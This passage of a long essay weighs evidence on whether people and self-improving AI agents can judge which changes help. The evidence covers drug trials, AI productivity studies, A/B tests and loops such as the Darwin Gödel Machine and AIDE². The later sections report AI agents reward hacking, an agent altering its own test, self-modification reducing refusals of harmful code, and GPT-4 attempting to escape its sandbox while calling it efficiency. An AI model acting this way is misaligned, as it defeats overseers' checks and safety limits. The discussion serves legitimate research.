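Stimulants may seem helpful partly because they make people work harder. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 adults methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo, one in each of four sessions at least a week apart. In each session, participants had to choose the most valuable combination of items that would fit in a knapsack. This can be difficult even with only 10 or 12 items, because an item that looks good on its own may not belong in the best combination.

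Participants found the best combination about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change this. The total value of their solutions was slightly lower on the drugs, although they put in more effort. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones when taking the placebo. On dextroamphetamine, they added or removed items about seven more times per attempt. But on all three drugs, each move gained less value because they searched less systematically. Participants whose moves were most productive on the placebo tended to fall below average on methylphenidate.

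Bowman and colleagues measured performance but not what participants thought of it. A student who judged the drugs by how long and hard she worked, though, would have wrongly decided that they helped. In the experiments on study methods, learners made the opposite mistake and took effort as a sign that a good method was failing.

Even without drugs, people may not recognise a good result on this task. In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) found that only a minority of participants solved the knapsack problems, and those who did appeared not to realise it. This makes sense, since someone who has found the best combination can be sure of it only after ruling out the others.

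However, students who use stimulants may be right that the drugs help them. Ilieva and Farah (2013), in *Enhancement stimulants*, asked 40 students who had taken them without a prescription to rate the effects on a scale where 4 meant no effect and 7 meant extremely helpful. On average, the students rated the effects on attention, energy and motivation above 6, but those on intelligence and memory only about 5. If a drug gets a student to start an essay she would otherwise put off, it helps her in a way that a laboratory test would probably miss. These students had chosen to take stimulants, so we might expect them to rate the drugs favourably.

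### Why evolution has not already made the change

Philosophers Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg proposed a way to predict which changes to people will have hidden costs. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), they point out that natural selection has been adjusting the human body and brain for a very long time, so we should be suspicious of a simple change that seems to be pure gain. For any proposed enhancement, we should ask why people have not already evolved to be that way. They consider three kinds of good answer:

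- Conditions have changed. A brain that used more energy would have been dangerous when food was scarce, but many people today could easily eat more.
- We want something that evolution does not select for. Contraception reduces reproduction, but it makes many people's lives better.
- Evolution could not have produced the change, for example because the intermediate steps would have been harmful.

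If none of these answers fits, the change probably has a cost that we have not noticed.

Evolution could have raised dopamine levels, because people already carry different versions of a gene that affects how quickly the brain breaks dopamine down. If more dopamine were always better, we would expect the version that leaves more of it in the brain to have spread to nearly everyone. But long concentration on dull tasks is probably more useful in exams and offices than it was in our ancestors' lives. We should therefore expect stimulants to help with such tasks and to have drawbacks elsewhere, which roughly fits the finding that people worked longer but less systematically.

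The heuristic is more useful for raising doubts about a change than for settling whether it helps. It doesn't estimate how large a hidden drawback will be, and people can easily think of an evolutionary story that fits results they already know. Someone with a plausible answer to Bostrom and Sandberg's question still needs to test the change.

### Programmers who thought AI made them faster

New tools should be easier to judge than drugs because they do not directly alter the user's brain. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from software projects they already worked on. Most of the tasks would take an hour or two. The programmers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then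 randomly decided whether they could use AI for it.

The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the study they thought it had reduced their time by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when the programmers were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts had also overestimated the benefit.

These programmers knew their projects well and had worked with and without AI many times, yet they were wrong about whether it sped them up or slowed them down. One reason may be that nobody does the same task twice, so a programmer who spends 90 minutes on a task with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without it.

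METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer AI tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the original group's result as essentially unchanged. This seems to be a mistake, because going from 19% slower to 18% faster is a large change, though an uncertain one.

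METR believes that AI probably did make programmers faster by early 2026, and by more than the experiment measured. Many programmers were so convinced of AI's value that they avoided working without it, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for this reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Programmers in the first trial may also have held back tasks, though to a lesser extent. One writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he kept back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

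Believing that a change helps can therefore make it harder to find out whether it does. METR has tried surveying AI users instead, but it regards surveys as a flawed complement to other evidence. METR (2026) notes that respondents have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

In early 2025, programmers thought AI sped them up, and they were apparently wrong. If they are right now, that does not show that their judgement has improved, because the tools have become much better since then. Even so, they may have a rough idea of where AI helps most. In one reanalysis of the second experiment, the estimated speed-up was 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the others.

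Speed on individual tasks also leaves out effects on other people. *Vibe Coding* cites data from Faros AI on 22,000 programmers in 4,000 teams. Individuals continued to produce more with AI, but code review time, bugs per programmer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than output. These are observational data from a vendor, so they do not prove that AI was the cause. But a programmer who looked only at her own output would not notice her colleagues' extra work.

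### How often experts' product ideas work

Websites provide far more data on whether experts can foresee the effects of a change. In an online controlled experiment, or A/B test, a company randomly shows some visitors its current site and others a changed version, then compares how the two groups behave. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) note in *Introduction and Motivation* that teams build features they believe are useful, but only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve. Another third made no clear difference, and the last third made things worse (Kohavi and Dmitriev, 2016).

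Success is rarer at some other companies. The following figures come from Kohavi, Tang and Xu, except those for Bing and Airbnb, which Kohavi gives in Lenny Distilled's *Most experiments fail*.

| Company or product | Ideas that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Microsoft overall | about 33% |
| Slack (ideas for raising revenue) | about 30% |
| Bing, Microsoft's search engine | about 15% |
| Netflix | about 10% |
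| Airbnb | about 8% |

Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, treat these success rates as rough estimates, because companies count successes differently and nobody knows the true rates. Luck also affects which ideas appear to succeed. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 ideas really help. Typical tests would detect 80 of them, but about 23 of the other 900 would also appear to succeed by chance, so about 22% of the apparent successes would be false. GrowthBook, a company that makes testing software, calculates the same figure.

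Bing (2013) links its low success rate to the fact that its engineers had already optimised the product heavily. This resembles Bostrom and Sandberg's argument about evolution. If many people have spent years improving a product, a newcomer who sees an easy improvement should ask why nobody has made it. Sometimes the reason is that the technology is new or that users want something different now, but often the idea doesn't work.

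Experts can have a low success rate without being bad at prediction. Tests are cheap for these companies, so it can make sense to test an idea with a 10% chance of working if a success would be worth a lot. A team that tests only its safest ideas will succeed more often but may achieve less. GrowthBook also attributes Microsoft's relatively high rate to teams refining their ideas before testing them.

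Cases in which experts misjudged particular ideas are better evidence of poor prediction. In 2012, a Bing employee suggested moving some of the text in advertisements into their headlines. The idea was given low priority and left for more than six months, until a programmer tried it because it was easy to code. It increased revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States, and raised revenue more than any other idea in Bing's history. At Amazon, a senior vice-president opposed a plan to recommend products based on what was in a customer's shopping basket, and its inventor was told to stop working on it. He tested it anyway, and it was a great success. Bing made the opposite mistake when it spent more than $25 million over about two years on integrating social media, which had no significant effect on its main measures.

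Kohavi, Tang and Xu also quote Regis Hadiaris of Quicken Loans, who said that after five years of running tests he could guess the outcome only about 33% of the time. If the possible outcomes are better, worse and no difference, a random guess would be right about as often.

Experienced testers do better at predicting the size of a typical effect. A 2023 article reported that rounding the corners of buttons and other elements on a web page increased clicks by 55%, based on only 919 visits. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, asked practitioners to predict the true effect. Among the 87 who had worked on more than ten tests, the median prediction was 0.1%. Three trials with about 7.1 million users in total then measured increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none statistically significant.

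The respondents volunteered for the poll, so they may not be typical. They could also get the answer right just by knowing that most design changes have almost no effect. That knowledge would protect a company from believing in a 55% gain, but it would not have helped anyone pick the Bing headline idea out of hundreds of others. These experts resemble Ana, who knew how many word pairs she would recall but not which ones.

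A company can still make good progress without knowing in advance which of its ideas will work, if it tests them. At Airbnb, 250 experiments on search over a year and a half increased conversion, the share of visitors who make a purchase, by a total of 6%. The average successful experiment added only 0.3%, which implies that about 20 of the 250 succeeded.

### From people to machines

Competence does not guarantee good judgement about changes. The programmers in METR's first trial were experts on their own code, and the employees of Bing and Amazon knew their products well, but they still made large mistakes about what would help. More competent people may still tend to judge changes better, because these studies did not compare the judgement of more and less skilled people.

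Some causes of human error may not apply to machines, so people's mistakes don't show that machines lack judgement too. People may like a stimulant because it lifts their mood, or an AI tool because it makes a task more pleasant. Such feelings wouldn't lead a program to choose the worse of two versions of itself if it compared them by their test scores. But a language model may have picked up mistaken beliefs about what works from the human writing it was trained on.

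The product experiments are probably a better guide to machines than the drug trials, because they depend less on how a change feels. Engineers who predicted the effects of a new page layout knew exactly what they had changed, but they were often wrong because the result depended on how millions of people would respond. An agent that rewrites its own memory code has a similar problem. It can know exactly what the new code does, but to predict how the code will affect its work, it must also predict how a language model will respond to different text. It may be better at this than people are at predicting other people. Tests of AI systems' own predictions are better evidence of this than any analogy with humans.

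Software is also much easier to test than a person. Ilieva and colleagues needed seven sessions per participant, spread over weeks, and three versions of every task, because people remember questions and improve with practice. An agent's developers can save a copy, modify it and give both versions the same tasks, and neither version will have any memory of earlier attempts. If METR could have copied its programmers, it could have compared each one on the same task with and without AI, instead of comparing different tasks. Language models often respond differently to the same input, so developers still have to run each version many times, but they can run many copies at once.

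Kohavi, Tang and Xu list four conditions for a useful controlled experiment, which help to show how far this advantage goes:

- The people or things in one group do not affect those in the other. Separate copies of an agent can meet this condition easily.
- There are enough of them, preferably thousands. Developers can make thousands of copies, but each run costs money and computing time.
- Changes are easy to make. This is true of prompts and code, and less true of a model's training.
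- There is an agreed measure that people can collect in practice. This is much harder for general reasoning than for clicks on a button.

Machines and companies both have difficulty choosing a measure of success, because a change can improve the measure while harming something it leaves out. Kohavi, Tang and Xu warn that a website could increase its short-term revenue by covering its pages with advertisements, which would make the site worse for its users. An agent that can run a million tests will make the same kind of mistake if its score leaves out something that matters.

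Being able to inspect software also helps, but mostly with ordinary code. An agent can read every line of its scaffold and log which parts run. It could discover, for example, that a new rule never changes its decisions, as the researchers found with AIDE². Its weights are much harder to interpret. This matters even when the agent edits only its scaffold, because the weights determine how it responds to the edit.

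Machines may also have more trouble than people in recognizing a bad change to themselves. A dose of amphetamine wears off within a day or so, and the person can then reconsider the experience with an unaltered brain. A change to an agent's code or weights lasts until someone reverses it. If the change makes the agent overrate its own work, as amphetamine seems to do to people, the agent may never reconsider it. This is another reason to keep the tests separate from the system.

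## Testing changes instead of predicting them

Airbnb improved its search results even though more than nine in ten of its engineers' ideas failed, because the engineers tested each one. Defenders of rapid self-improvement can likewise argue that a machine that cannot foresee which changes will help can still make many changes, run each version on a set of tasks and keep the best. This is the most practical reply to doubts about a machine's judgement, and researchers have built several systems that work this way.

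### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replace the proofs of the original Gödel machine with tests. They point out that even a change that seems helpful is hard to judge in advance. For example, giving a coding agent an extra tool for running tests may confuse it if the tool was designed for a different setup.

The system starts with one simple coding agent, a language model that can run commands and can view or overwrite whole files. It then repeats four steps:

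1. It picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own performance on a coding benchmark and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts some of the benchmark's tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

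An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working children)

The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents with few working children. If neither has any children, an agent that solves 50% of the tasks is about ten times as likely to be picked as one that solves 20%. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, the two are about equally likely to be picked if the weaker one still has none.

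Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench, which consists of problems in real Python projects, and 80 on Polyglot, which has programming exercises in several languages. The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% in about two weeks on SWE-bench, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. Many of the new features would be familiar to programmers, such as viewing part of a file, replacing a single passage of text, or making several attempts and having a model choose the best.

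To find out which parts of the loop mattered, Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

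The version without an archive is the most informative about judgement. Its agents could edit themselves as freely as those in the full system, but it built on each new agent that could still edit code, regardless of its score. This version gained three points on one benchmark and none on the other. Self-modification produced large gains only when test results influenced which agents the system built on.

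The system gained 30 points on SWE-bench when the editing agent could improve and 19 when the starting agent made every edit, so much of the progress did not require a better editor.

Always building on the best agent worked less well than the full system, perhaps because some useful changes look harmful at first. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that rejected every drop in score would have ended that lineage before it produced the best agent. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Luck may therefore explain some of the differences in the table, but it can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 50% and 23%.

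Some of the gains carried over to new conditions. The agent that developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, about twice as many as the starting agent. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of a SWE-bench sample, compared with 19% for the starting agent. But the agent that developed on Polyglot beat the starting agent by only a little over one percentage point when Zhang and colleagues ran it with either of two other models. Its changes may mostly have made up for weaknesses in the model it developed with.

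### AIDE²

AIDE², the system that proposed 99 rewrites in eight days, uses the stricter rule described earlier. It keeps a rewrite only if the new agent's average score on private data (its grade) beats the best so far. An outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent, which works on three kinds of research task: training machine learning models, writing algorithms for difficult puzzles, and improving the scaffolds of other agents. The inner agent sees only a public score while it works. Every candidate has the same budget, so none can win by having a larger one.

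Srikanth and colleagues report that the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The seven accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. For comparison, an agent that people at their company, Weco, had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two further runs produced two and four accepted rewrites.

One of the main changes was to how the inner agent searches for solutions. The original agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, ranging from cautious edits to complete rewrites, and regularly tries a different strategy on its best solution to avoid getting stuck.

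Srikanth and colleagues then compared the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the run:

| Benchmark | Original agent | Final agent | Agent developed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (machine learning research) | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |
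| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent beat the original on all four, and it clearly beat the agent developed by people on two. None of the tasks in the run resembled weather forecasting, but the final agent found nearly the same improvements to a forecasting model in all three attempts. The original and the agent developed by people each found a comparable solution at most once.

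The new code also helped other language models. On ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the final agent's code, while Fable 5, a stronger model, scored 1,796 with the original code. On MLE-Bench, however, the new code made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

An intelligence explosion would also need the improved agents to be better at making improvements. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by giving the outer role to the agent from step 47 in three runs and to the agent developed by people in three others. All six runs started from the same inner agent and lasted 50 steps. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the step-47 agent and 0.782 with the agent developed by people. Runs with the step-47 agent came close to their final level after about 20 steps instead of 40, but the researchers consider the test inconclusive because three runs per agent are too few when results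 vary this much.

In both AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine, people chose the tasks and the scoring in advance, and neither system could change the weights of its language models. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit its rules for keeping agents and choosing parents, and AIDE² could not edit its rule for accepting rewrites. In the main AIDE² run, the outer agent also stayed the same.

### What an acceptance rate tells us

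AIDE² accepted a proposal only if it set a new record, and about 7% did. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept any new agent that could still edit code, which was about half of them on SWE-bench. Because the standards differ, the two rates don't show which system's proposals were better.

New records can also happen by luck. Suppose that all 99 of AIDE²'s rewrites had been exactly as good as the original and their grades had varied only by chance. The second agent to receive a grade would have had a one in two chance of setting a record, the third a one in three chance, and so on. The expected number of accepted rewrites is then

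1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The three actual runs accepted seven, two and four rewrites, an average of 4.3. The number accepted is therefore not evidence that the rewrites helped. The four outside benchmarks do provide evidence, because the final agent's advantage over the original on them is mostly far too large to be luck.

The rule can also reject good changes. Several of the rejected rewrites had grades only 0.004 to 0.007 below the best agent's. That gap is small compared with the variation between runs, so these rewrites may have helped, done harm or made no difference.

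Finding the share of changes that truly help requires retesting all the proposals, including the rejected ones, on many new tasks. Hu and Tang (2026) did this in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, using Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions. They scored every candidate on 600 tasks that had played no part in producing or selecting the rewrites. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were better than the version they would have replaced, depending on the model and the type of task. On average, these later rewrites lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 percentage points. The models were small, so these figures may not apply to the best current systems, although somewhat stronger models did little better.

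### Why the winner looks better than it is

Testing works well when scores are accurate, but most scores depend partly on luck. Suppose a system tests 100 separate changes to itself, none of which has any effect. Each version attempts 100 tasks and has a 50% chance of solving each one, so the scores have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of the 100 scores is expected to be about 2.5 standard deviations too high, or about 62%, so the system will record a 12-point gain from a change that had no effect.

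When several candidates are tested, the best score tends to be too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it gets worse as the number of candidates grows. The best of four is expected to score about 1.0 standard deviations too high, and the best of 16 about 1.8.

If some changes really are better than others, part of the winner's lead is real. When true effects and luck both follow bell curves, that part is

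s² ÷ (s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the true effects and e is the standard deviation due to luck. If s is 2 points and e is 5, only 14% of the lead is real. The best of 100 candidates will then score about 13.5 points above the average candidate but will really be only about 1.9 points better.

This matters most when the average change does harm, as it did in Hu and Tang's experiments. If the average candidate is 5 points worse than the current version, the winner will appear 8.5 points better but will really be about 3 points worse. A loop that keeps whatever scores highest will accept it, and its logs will show steady progress while the system gets worse.

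The system could instead demand a larger gain before it accepts a change. Hu and Tang give a formula for the best threshold when the errors are independent:

threshold = average harm × e² ÷ s²

In this example, the threshold is 5 × 25 ÷ 4, or about 31 points. Almost no candidate would reach that, so the system would stop changing. With 16 times as many tasks, e would fall to 1.25 points and the threshold to about 2. More accurate testing lets a system accept much smaller improvements, but it has to run 1,600 tasks per candidate instead of 100.

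Hu and Tang found that the number of tasks used to select rewrites made a large difference. They set out their hypotheses in advance and ran loops that kept the best-scoring rewrite. With 16 tasks for selection, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on those tasks than on new ones. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on Polyglot may contain a similar error. The starting agent scored about 14% on both the 50 tasks used during the run and the full benchmark. The best agent scored 38.0% on those 50 tasks but only 30.7% on the full benchmark, though the other tasks may have been harder for that agent. The gain of 16.5 points on the full benchmark is substantial, but much smaller than the 24 points on the tasks used for selection.

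A rewrite that scores well by luck can also cause problems later. Srikanth and colleagues note that once their loop accepts a rewrite by mistake, every later rewrite builds on it. And because the accepted rewrite's score is too high, a real improvement may fail to beat it.

### Held-out evaluation

The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on tasks that were not used to select it. Its luck on the first test does not carry over, so the new score is correct on average. Hu and Tang recommend testing both the starting version and the current version on new tasks. With 64 such tasks, the estimated gain was correct on average, but a single estimate was typically off by about 6 points.

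AIDE² uses this idea in two ways. During the run, private scores keep it from accepting agents that do well only on the data they can see. About a quarter of the graded rewrites it rejected had beaten the best agent on the public score, so a loop that relied on public scores could have accepted them. AIDE² also tests the final agent on outside benchmarks, which had no influence on its selection. They are better evidence than the agent's private grade, which may be partly luck because the loop chose the agent for scoring high on it.

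Held-out tasks lose this advantage if developers use them repeatedly. Suppose a team tests its final agent on these tasks, gets a disappointing score, and tries the runner-up, continuing until an agent does well. The team is now using those tasks to select an agent, so the winner's curse applies again.

A system can also make poor choices along the way even if its final result is measured accurately. When Hu and Tang used more tasks to select changes, their loops made larger real gains at classifying questions but not at school mathematics. Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting changes, including statistical tests, but over whole runs none did better than keeping the highest-scoring version. Better measurement helps little if few of the proposed changes are good.

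### When the score is a poor proxy

Testing on more tasks reduces the effect of luck on the score, but it does not help if the score measures the wrong thing. For example, an agent scored on how fast its programs run on one test input may write programs that are fast only on that input. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises its score without a matching improvement in what the score is supposed to measure.

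In at least one experiment, agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine raised a score without solving the problem behind it. In AIDE², such reward hacking became less common over time, even though the loop selects for high scores. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by asking their agents to speed up small programs for graphics chips, a kind of task that was not part of the run. The agents could measure each program's speed only in isolation. The researchers then used the programs in training real neural networks. They counted a case as reward hacking if a program was at least slightly faster in isolation but lost more than half of that speed-up in real use, or crashed.

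The original agent engaged in reward hacking in 55% of 38 cases. The rate fell to 39% for the agent from step 47, the same as for the agent developed by people, and the final agent still did it in 32%. The loop had no instruction to reduce reward hacking, so selection on a score does not always make this problem worse. With only 38 cases, some of the fall may be luck.

Srikanth and colleagues do not know which rewrites were responsible. One plausible explanation is that the loop selected agents by their private scores. A trick that worked only on the public data would not have helped an agent get selected, so the loop favoured agents whose solutions also worked on other data. The final agent's prompts also include a reminder that hidden data will determine the language model's score. If this explanation is right, the people who separated the two scores deserve much of the credit.

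The final agent also repaired one of its own tests, a scoring program that failed every test case for a task whenever one crashed. The repair was useful, but an agent that can repair its test may also be able to weaken it. Part of the rise in the grade may also come from the better test instead of a better agent.

### Harm that nobody measures

A change can also damage qualities that the score doesn't measure. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, but they warn that if a benchmark does not cover safety, repeated self-modification could make safety problems worse.

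In the experiment by Shao and colleagues described earlier, a coding agent that learned from its own work became much more willing to write harmful code. They found a similar problem in a system that improves its workflow, the series of steps an agent follows. The system tested workflows on ordinary programming problems for 20 rounds, and the researchers chose the one that performed best. With that workflow, the agent refused 5.6% of requests to write harmful code, down from 36.3%.

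The winning workflow makes three attempts at a problem and combines them into a final answer. The combining step tends to prefer the most detailed attempt, which is often a good way to choose between programs. But when the request is harmful, the most detailed attempt can also be the most dangerous. The workflow looks harmless, so a person who read it without testing it on such requests would probably have approved it.

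The speed of the decline varied too. When models trained on data they had generated themselves, their safety declined gradually, even if the data contained nothing harmful. When Shao and colleagues simulated the customer service agent that learns to give refunds, it behaved well for more than 50 rounds, so a safety check at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. Then a single unreasonable refund earned it a high rating, and its safety collapsed by round 60.

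Later studies also report that self-modification can make agents less safe. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which the language model stays the same and only the agent's memory grows. The researchers compare how often attacks on the agents succeed before and after they gather experience on websites or from harmless tasks in a simulated household. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that experience from harmless tasks alone can make such attacks more successful. It also reports that changes to models, tools and workflows have reduced safety, mostly in agents that work with text and code.

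An agent's scores on capability tests can improve while its safety gets worse. In *SEABench* (2026), agents that had modified themselves completed 340 of 720 tasks, compared with 257 for the original agents, but they also had safety failures that the researchers attribute to the modifications. The researchers searched for situations that would cause problems, so these results do not measure how common such failures are in ordinary use.

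One answer is to measure safety as well and reject any change that reduces it. This would probably have caught the fall in refusals before it became large, but it protects only the qualities that someone thought to test, and each additional test costs money. Repairing the damage afterwards seems harder. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Extra safety training raised a self-trained model's score on a safety test only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

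Self-modification can also improve qualities that a system doesn't measure, as when reward hacking fell in AIDE². But without measuring a quality, the system can't detect whether it has improved or worsened. According to the survey, it is still an open question whether a self-modifying system can preserve its safety without any human input.

### Who supplies the judgement?

Defenders are right that a system can improve itself without being good at predicting which changes will help. Premise 4 of the argument for an intelligence explosion requires a machine to recognise improvements, which it may do by testing. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² do this well enough to make real gains in programming and some kinds of research.

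But they do so with tests designed by people, who decided which tasks matter, what counts as success and which data to hide from the agents. The language models supplied ideas and working code, and the tests showed that some of those ideas were improvements. Without the tests, the systems would have had little basis for choosing which changes to keep. Most of the judgement about changes therefore came from the people who designed the loop.

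*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) describes six language models that had to judge for themselves which changes helped. They could rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. They wrote their own test questions, judged the answers and decided when to stop. In some runs, their only instruction was to create a better version of themselves, and they had to decide what "better" meant.

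To check the changes from those runs, Stroganov had five of the six models answer their own test questions under the old and new prompts. Each model, still using the old prompt, then chose the better answer to each question without knowing which prompt had produced it. A choice counted only if it stayed the same when the answers appeared in the opposite order. Stroganov could not check the sixth model, Gemini 3 Pro, because its provider had withdrawn it.

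| Model | Drafts kept (all runs) | New version better | Old version better | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25 of 88 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27 of 85 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 113 of 138 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 123 of 146 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 243 of 252 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o had by far the highest acceptance rate, 96%, but none of its sampled changes made a detectable difference. It called one revision a "remarkable evolution", though the revision mostly replaced some adjectives and headings. GPT-5.1 kept lengthening its prompt, and its answers tended to get worse. The two Claude models rejected most of their own drafts and soon stopped. Most of their successful changes were the first ones they made. Of their six later changes, two helped, two hurt and two made no clear difference.

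This is a small study of models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better. The models also judged their own changes, so they may have had the same blind spots when judging the changes as when making them. They held 3,727 test conversations in all, so a lack of testing does not explain their failure. Stroganov searched 631 of their explanations and evaluations for any sign that they had considered whether a result might be luck, and found none.

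Machines may learn to design good tests, just as they learned to write good code, especially where a computer can check results automatically. But designing a test for general intelligence requires deciding what matters, noticing what the score leaves out and recognising when agents have begun to exploit it. A system that gets any of these wrong cannot discover the mistake by running the same test again.

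## Whether better problem-solvers are better at improving themselves

Premise 5 of the argument for an intelligence explosion is that each improved machine is at least as good as its predecessor at finding and recognising the next improvement. Most self-improvement loops select agents for their scores on some task, so the premise holds for them only if skill at the task carries over to self-improvement.

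There is good reason to expect a coding agent that gets better at fixing other people's programs to also get better at improving itself, because it modifies itself by writing code. Zhang and colleagues point out that most other tasks lack this link. If a loop selected agents for writing poetry, the winners would write better poems but might be no better at changing their own code. Even in coding, the two skills differ, because a benchmark problem usually describes what is wrong with a program, while an agent that edits itself has to work that out.

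### Weaker and stronger models in the Self-Taught Optimizer

One of the first experiments of this kind with language models already showed that the two skills can come apart. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with an "improver", a short program that takes a piece of code, asks a language model for better versions and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is itself a piece of code, so it can also work on itself:

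Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, and L is the language model, which never changes. The score û is the average quality of the solutions an improver produces on ordinary tasks. The loop therefore selects improvers that are good at improving other programs, in the hope that they will also be good at improving themselves.

The main task was a puzzle in which a program must work out which digits of a string determine its label, even though some labels are wrong. With GPT-4, average performance on new puzzles rose over the first few rounds, but it fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only three of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs produced an improvement of at least 3%.

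Yet the original improver scored higher at the start with GPT-3.5, averaging 65% against 61% with GPT-4, mainly because GPT-4 wrote more ambitious solutions that ran out of time. Choosing a model by its starting score would have meant picking the one that went on to make its improver worse. A score on one task can therefore be a poor guide to how well a model will improve its improver. But the experiment does not show that ability is irrelevant to self-improvement, since GPT-4 was the more capable model overall.

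GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable ideas but implemented them badly. In some cases, it wrote an improver that replaced random pieces of text in a program, which did little damage to a short puzzle solution but much more to the improver's own longer code. In others, most of its proposals were harmful, so an improver that accidentally returned its input unchanged scored best, and progress stopped.

GPT-4's improved improver also beat the original on five new tasks. On one of them, a well-known logic problem, it scored 75%, compared with 21% for the original. But individual runs did not improve steadily. Zelikman and colleagues say this is because the scores are partly random and because an improver that does better on ordinary tasks need not be better at improving itself.

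GPT-4 was less careful than GPT-3.5 in one respect. When Zelikman and colleagues asked each model for 10,000 improvements, GPT-4 tried to run code outside its sandbox (a restriction on what the code can do) in 0.42% of them, compared with 0.12% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 typically described these changes as making the program more efficient.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2025) studies the same problem in agents that edit their own code. A system that keeps many versions of itself has to choose which one to build on next. The Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, another self-improving coding agent, both favour versions with high benchmark scores. Wang and colleagues argue that this can be a mistake, because a high-scoring agent's descendants may never improve, while a weaker agent's descendants may end up far ahead. They call this the "metaproductivity–performance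 mismatch".

To measure it, they borrow the biological term "clade", which here means an agent together with all its descendants. An agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) is how good the best member of its clade can be expected to be when the search ends:

CMP(a) = expected value of the highest U(a′) among all agents a′ in the clade of a

U is performance on the benchmark. Nobody knows an agent's CMP while the search is still running, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by pooling the clade's results so far:

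estimated CMP(a) = tests passed by the clade ÷ tests taken by the clade

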